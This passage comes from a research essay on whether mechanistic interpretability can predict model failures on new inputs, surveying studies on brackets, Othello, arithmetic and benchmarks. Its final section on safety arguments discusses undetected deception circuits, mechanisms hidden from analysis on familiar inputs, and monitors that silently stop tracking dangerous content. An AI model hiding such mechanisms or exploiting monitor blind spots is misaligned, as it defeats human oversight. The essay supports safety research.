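Li and colleagues argue the opposite, that a feature is worth knowing about if it predicts behavior, whatever its role. They cite genetics research linking red hair to tolerance of painkillers. A doctor could use that link without believing that hair color affects pain. They also question interventions' reputation as the best evidence, because disabling one part of a complicated network can disturb others.

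Both studies contain evidence against the simplest version of the causal view. Huang and colleagues found features in early layers that strongly controlled the model's answers but poorly predicted whether those answers were right, probably because the model computes these features easily in either case. A causal role is therefore not enough to make a feature a good predictor, and it doesn't seem strictly necessary either. When the names task had new wording, a probe trained on the activations outside the located variable scored 0.749, compared with 0.665 for the same kind of probe trained on the variable.

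Much of the disagreement arises because the studies held different things fixed. Huang and colleagues studied a single model and changed its inputs. A feature the model doesn't use won't necessarily keep tracking correct answers when the inputs change, so it helps to know which features produce the answers.

Li and colleagues compared many networks, using a feature that only had to distinguish networks that nest from networks that count. They measured it on familiar strings, so the shift to new strings couldn't affect the measurement. A change in how the networks are trained matters more for their method, because it could break the link between the heads and the rule. When they tested networks with unfamiliar settings, the score for the heads dropped from 0.85 to 0.73. The correlation weakened in a new population of networks, much as one would expect on the causal view.

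The absence of these heads is useful evidence that a network will probably count instead of nest, but strengthening a network's sign-matching heads to make it nest more reliably could make it nest less reliably. Li and colleagues' approach is also hard to apply to a single large language model, because there is usually no population of hundreds of similar models to compare.

I don't think it is settled whether causal features generalize better. Campos and colleagues note that other studies have also reached conflicting results, and their own gain appeared in one model and under one kind of shift.

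### Judging interpretations by the failures they predict

Lee and colleagues, who gave the example of a translation neuron that could represent either doctors or men, propose making prediction a standard for interpretability research. They argue that an interpretation should be falsifiable and reproducible, and should predict failures before anyone observes them. For example, someone who found that a translation model's features for gender and profession were entangled could test the model on sentences about women doctors, even if nobody had noticed a bias and the training data contained no such sentences.

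They rated four common families of methods against these three standards. No family met all three, and attention patterns met none. This is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' results, in which attention patterns did predict behavior, though only in small networks that could follow either of two clearly defined rules.

*Pando*, a benchmark from April 2026, applies a version of the predictive standard. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules about ten listed attributes. Another language model saw ten of one model's decisions and the output of one interpretability tool, then had to predict that model's other decisions.

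Predictions about models that gave no explanations were 75.0% accurate without a tool. The best tool, which estimates how much each attribute contributed to a decision, raised accuracy to 79.7%. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, two of the most widely used methods for looking inside language models, did not reliably help. When Zhong and colleagues trained models to explain their rules honestly, predictions made by reading the explanations were 81.8% accurate.

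The failed tools' outputs depended mostly on which attribute was examined, whether or not that attribute affected the decision. This supports the causal side, since the useful signal tracked what drove the output. The best tool raised the score for identifying the right attributes from 61.6% to 78.4%, but prediction accuracy rose by only 4.7 percentage points because the predictor also needed the exact thresholds in each rule. *Pando* tests predictions on held-out decisions, but not on a different kind of input.

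*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that involves a distribution shift. Entrants predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad mathematics problem will still solve altered versions of it. For one problem, which asks for a length in a triangle, the organizers wrote a program that calculates the answer for different side lengths, so they can generate many variants and check the model on each. A prediction of failure is right if the model gets most of the variants wrong.

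In early trials with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a simple probe was 58.37% accurate and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while reasoning was 69.23% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error were about 7.5 and 10 percentage points, respectively, so it is uncertain which was more accurate. The probe showed no clear advantage over the uncertainty classifier, and any method based on a mechanism would have to predict more accurately than that classifier to justify the extra work.

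The rules of the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* let entrants use output probabilities as well as weights and activations. An entry could therefore win without identifying any mechanism, so the ranking alone won't show whether understanding a model improves the forecasts. The schedule on the challenge's website listed an entry deadline of October 25, 2026 and a workshop on December 11.

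## What the successful settings have in common

Predictions from a known mechanism have held in some settings and failed in others, and the successes are not equally informative. Here are the main ones, roughly in order of date:

| Case | How new the inputs were | Did the forecast come first? | Would test accuracy have given it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformers repeat random tokens | Almost certainly absent from training, and unlike ordinary text | The account implied it, but nobody registered it | No |
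| CLIP labels a dog with dollar signs "piggy bank" | Photographs with added symbols | Yes, but the researchers reported only attacks that worked | No |
| GPT-2 Small errs more often when both names repeat | Sentences of a new form | Apparently | No |
| Othello model follows an edited board | Internal states that no game produces, so not new inputs | Yes | No |
| Fourier formula gives the right sums | Held out of training, but the researchers had run the network on all of them | No | Yes |
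| One-layer network misses long carries | Sums of a rare kind | Unclear | No |
| GPT-J's wrong answers are often off by ten | Not new | No | No |
| Mistral and Gemma miss carries when the tens digits sum to 9 | New sums, sorted by where the carries fall | Yes | No |
| Small language models accept a solution with the same error twice | New solutions, though the researchers had recorded attention on similar ones | Partly | No |
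| A position variable picks out Llama's right answers | Sentences with Chinese names | Yes, for each sentence | No, but output confidence gave part of it |
| Attention heads pick out the bracket networks that nest | Strings on which two rules disagree | Yes, for networks not used to fit the predictor | No, but training settings did better on similar networks |
| "@@" disrupts line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prose with a marker that the researchers had studied only in code | Yes, but unregistered | No |

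Several features of these settings might explain the successes. Comparing a setting that has a feature with one that lacks it gives some idea of how much the feature matters.

### An exact rule behind the task

Addition, Othello and bracket matching each have a rule that settles every case, so researchers who think a network follows the rule can work out what it should do on any input. Huang and colleagues' tasks come close to testing whether having such a rule helps. Finding the name that appears only once and comparing a price with two limits are procedures, while naming a city's country depends on memorized facts.

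On the procedural tasks, copying the known variable predicted behavior better than the model's confidence did, by about 0.23 in AUC-ROC, with Chinese names and with a new currency symbol. The advantage was only 0.03 when the city questions changed language and 0.04 when an exam question had a misleading extra option. But it was 0.19 for cities with unusual examples, so Huang and colleagues' conclusion that memorized tasks favor confidence scores is too broad. They also note that the properties of these tasks often occur together. The procedural tasks are also the ones whose mechanisms researchers understand best, so either property could explain the difference.

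A network can train on data that follow an exact rule without learning the rule. Championship Othello games follow the same rules as random ones, but a model trained on championship games soon made illegal moves when researchers replaced a few of its legal moves with others.

Even when a network's answers fit the rule, its mechanism may not be the obvious one. The textbook way to check brackets of several types is to keep a list of the brackets still open, called a stack, and compare each closing bracket with the latest entry. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) reports that transformers with near-perfect accuracy on such strings usually lack the attention patterns a stack would produce. According to its theory, even uniform attention is enough.

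Nor is an exact rule necessary. Nothing precise determines what counts as a piggy bank, and the dollar signs still had the predicted effect.

### Inputs that researchers can list or generate

Researchers who can list every input can check whether an account holds for all of them, but doing so leaves no inputs untested, as happened with the 12,769 pairs in modular addition. Being able to generate inputs with chosen properties is more useful. Mistral and Gemma learned from ordinary text, but sums are easy to construct, so Baeumel and colleagues could build five sets that differed in where the carries fell. Nobody can construct photographs as systematically, and the ten sample patches from the activation atlas are weak evidence of how often such patches work in general.

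An input generator helps only if it varies something that affects the answer. Rai and colleagues' generator for their parenthesis task changed a three-digit number that had no effect on the answer. Controlling the inputs makes it easier to establish that a prediction succeeded, but there is no reason to think it makes the mechanism apply to more inputs.

### New inputs made of familiar parts

A random sequence contains only tokens that the network has seen many times, so the first layers can turn each one into the kind of activation that the later steps normally receive. The one-layer version of the image generator that adds letters could not do this for varied handwriting, and it failed until the researchers added an MLP that separated the letters.

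Familiar parts are not enough, however. Bracket strings contain just two symbols, so only their arrangement can be new. Li and colleagues found that only 77% of the heads that tracked nesting violations on familiar strings still did so on new ones. The "@@" marker was also familiar to Claude, but it caused problems because of where it appeared.

### Indifference to content

An induction head copies a token regardless of its meaning, which explains why an account based on a Harry Potter paragraph also held for random tokens. By contrast, the rule for the Othello neuron L1N421 applies to only one line of squares on the board.

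Feucht and colleagues found two copying routes in Llama-2-7b, and only the one that ignores meaning worked on random tokens, which have no meaning.

The same indifference makes some errors predictable, such as the mistaken "Dursley" after "Mrs".

### How much the mechanism does, and how much of it researchers know

The modular addition network seems to have had no backup method, so explaining one mechanism explained nearly all of its behavior. In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, other heads took over when researchers ablated the main name-mover heads.

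Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that the amount of compensation varies between inputs. They compare it with a neuroscience result. Briefly silencing a song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing at once, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the region. In both brains and networks, the effect of an intervention depends partly on how the rest of the system responds.

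Backups may also fail on new inputs. Li and colleagues suspect this is why ablating attention in their bracket networks had a much larger effect on new strings than on familiar ones.

Researchers can also understand only part of a mechanism that produces nearly all of a behavior. Huang and colleagues found that a more complete understanding helps prediction, at least on familiar questions. The more reliably they could change a model's answers by swapping a variable, the better that variable predicted which answers were right. This relationship disappeared once the swaps worked almost every time.

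Some predictions require a more complete account of the mechanism than others. An incomplete account of line breaking in Claude was enough to predict that "@@" would disrupt a newline, but not by how much. Proving a network's accuracy on every input requires a far more complete account, as it did for small networks that find the largest of four numbers.

### The first-symbol heuristic and weight decay

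The clearest evidence that training can remove a rival mechanism comes from the bracket networks that accept a new string if it begins with "(" and reject it if it begins with ")". On familiar strings, they must use something other than the first symbol.

The nesting rule rejects all the new strings, while the first-symbol rule rejects only the 55% or so that begin with ")". Eighteen networks behaved like the first-symbol rule, and their judgments of individual strings were almost identical. All 18 were among the 30 networks with one layer and no weight decay. Another 60 one-layer networks had weight decay, and all of them counted instead.

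Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule is left over from early training, and the training history supports this. Unregularized one-layer networks that ended up counting often went through a stage in which their accuracy on new strings matched that of the rule. When Li and colleagues checked individual judgments at saved points in training, networks with that accuracy were almost always using the first symbol. If the rule is a leftover, weight decay would gradually erase it. They infer the leftover circuit from the networks' behavior and have not located it in the weights.

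Weight decay doesn't generally make a network's behavior on new strings easy to predict. It pushed two-layer networks toward nesting but one-layer and three-layer networks toward counting, and the three-layer networks still varied widely. It also made some sign-matching heads more common, even though ablating those heads improved nesting. Weight decay can narrow the set of possible mechanisms by removing leftover ones, but we still can't predict from this which mechanism will remain.

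### Random routes and expert routes

Training data can also make a model less likely to learn competing mechanisms. A model trained on championship Othello games can predict many moves by recognizing openings and expert habits. These are nearly useless for predicting random play, so the best method is to track the board. That would explain why only the model trained on random games handled altered moves well.

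The comparison is weakened by the large difference in training data between the two Othello models. Li and colleagues trained one on about 112,000 championship games and the other on 20 million random games. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) varied the amount of data and tested models on producing two legal moves in a row. A model trained on 200,000 random games failed 43.6% of the time, compared with 5.2% for one trained on the full random set. A model trained on all the championship games failed 28.1% of the time on championship games. If the random-play model had been trained on as few games as the championship model, it might have failed on detours too.

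The championship model's board was also less accurate to begin with, which was an early sign of possible trouble. The best nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4% of its squares, or about six per board, while the other model's best probe misclassified 1.7%, or about one per board.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* offers a better comparison. It trained models on directions for taxi routes through Manhattan, then sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with another legal one.

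| Training routes | Number of routes | Valid routes when 1% of turns change |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 69% |
| Shortest paths with varying traffic | 31 million | 52% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 99% |

Training on ten times as many efficient routes did not make a model more robust. The last two models were the same size and their data differed only threefold, so variety probably matters more than quantity, although the experiment doesn't fully separate them. Even the random-walk model had not learned a correct map. A correct map allows the same continuations after any two routes to the same place, but the model failed half of the tests of this, and the map implied by its directions contained physically impossible streets.

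### Luck, selection and high accuracy

Researchers are more likely to publish a prediction that worked than one that didn't. They may also revise an account after a failure, as happened with neuron L1N421, so that the published version fits. How many failed predictions remain unpublished is unknown, but some successes would need an implausible number of them. If seven of 180 character pairs disrupt a newline, a researcher choosing pairs at random would need about 26 attempts on average to find one. (A researcher who tried symbols from programming would need fewer.)

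Interpretability papers may also overstate their findings. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as claiming more than the method supports, and one common pattern was describing a result from a single distribution as if it were general. The comparison measures wording, and verbs such as "encodes" may be only convention, so it doesn't show that half of the findings would fail on new inputs.

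The models' high accuracy is a simpler explanation for other successes, such as the Fourier formula's correct sums and the legal moves in ordinary new Othello games. But it can't explain why all of Mistral's first-digit errors in the carry tests came from sums whose tens digits add up to 9. Selective reporting is also unlikely to explain this result, because Baeumel and colleagues reported all five sets and Gemma showed the same pattern.

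Two other cases are about as well supported. Other researchers have repeated the random-token test on many models, and all four models in Bertolazzi and colleagues' study struggled with solutions that contained the same error twice. The "@@" result is weaker because it comes from one model and a few examples, though the comparison with 179 other pairs strengthens it. The bracket study reported results for all the networks in its population, so selection is not a concern. Examining the heads in that study was useful only for networks with unfamiliar training settings.

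In the successful cases, researchers knew of some information that the mechanism does not use or distinguish. Induction heads do not use a token's meaning. Mistral makes little use of the units digits when it writes the first of three digits, and the consistency heads compare two numbers without checking the sum. The researchers then chose inputs where the missing information mattered or, with random tokens, didn't exist. They needed much less than a complete account of the network to do this.

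### What an argument for safety would need

Each successful forecast covers one kind of input, but an argument that a model is safe on untested inputs has to cover every input it might receive. Sharkey and colleagues discuss an especially ambitious version of this argument, which would show that the model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately behave badly.

Such a claim depends on having examined everything relevant. Barez and colleagues describe a team that analyzes 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception, though the circuit could be in the other 70%. They recommend stating how much was examined, for instance by reporting that no such circuit appeared among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores. But as in the first-symbol networks, a mechanism can have no detectable effect on familiar inputs and still control the answers to new ones,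 so ranking components by their effect on familiar inputs could miss it.

The argument would also need evidence that the analysis remains valid on new inputs. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet first released in 2024, makes this a condition for using interpretability in a safety case. It reports two encouraging observations, which it calls very preliminary. Features extracted using only text also responded to images, and a feature for security vulnerabilities responded both to discussions of them and to vulnerable code.

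A circuit's algorithm may persist even when its individual components change. Hu and colleagues cite work in which circuits kept roughly the same algorithm during training and across model sizes despite such changes. A safety argument that depends on one head or feature could therefore stop applying when the developer releases a new version of the model.

Researchers would then have to limit what the unexplained remainder could do. To guarantee that limit, they would need a mathematical proof for every input in a specified distribution, which requires exact definitions of the distribution and of unsafe behavior. Sharkey and colleagues think such proofs for large, general models are well beyond what mechanistic interpretability can currently support.

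Large language models have some of these helpful properties. Their inputs are made of familiar tokens, they contain mechanisms, such as induction heads, that work on almost any content, and some of what they do, such as arithmetic, follows exact rules. But no exact rule defines a harmful answer, and researchers can't generate a representative sample of what users and attackers will write. Many rules and backup heads contribute to a single output. Even for a simple sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features that Anthropic used to trace the computation left out part of what the model does. The models' training text is also mostly writing that people produced for a purpose, so it may resemble championship games more than random ones.

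For now, mechanistic findings are more useful for choosing tests than for replacing them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, takes this view of research on refusals. Knowing that refusal depends on certain layers or directions in one family of models can suggest how to check whether a safeguard works against other attacks, but it doesn't certify the model as safe. Developers also need to keep checking any monitor built on such a finding, because, as Barez and colleagues warn, a feature can stop tracking dangerous content without producing an error message.
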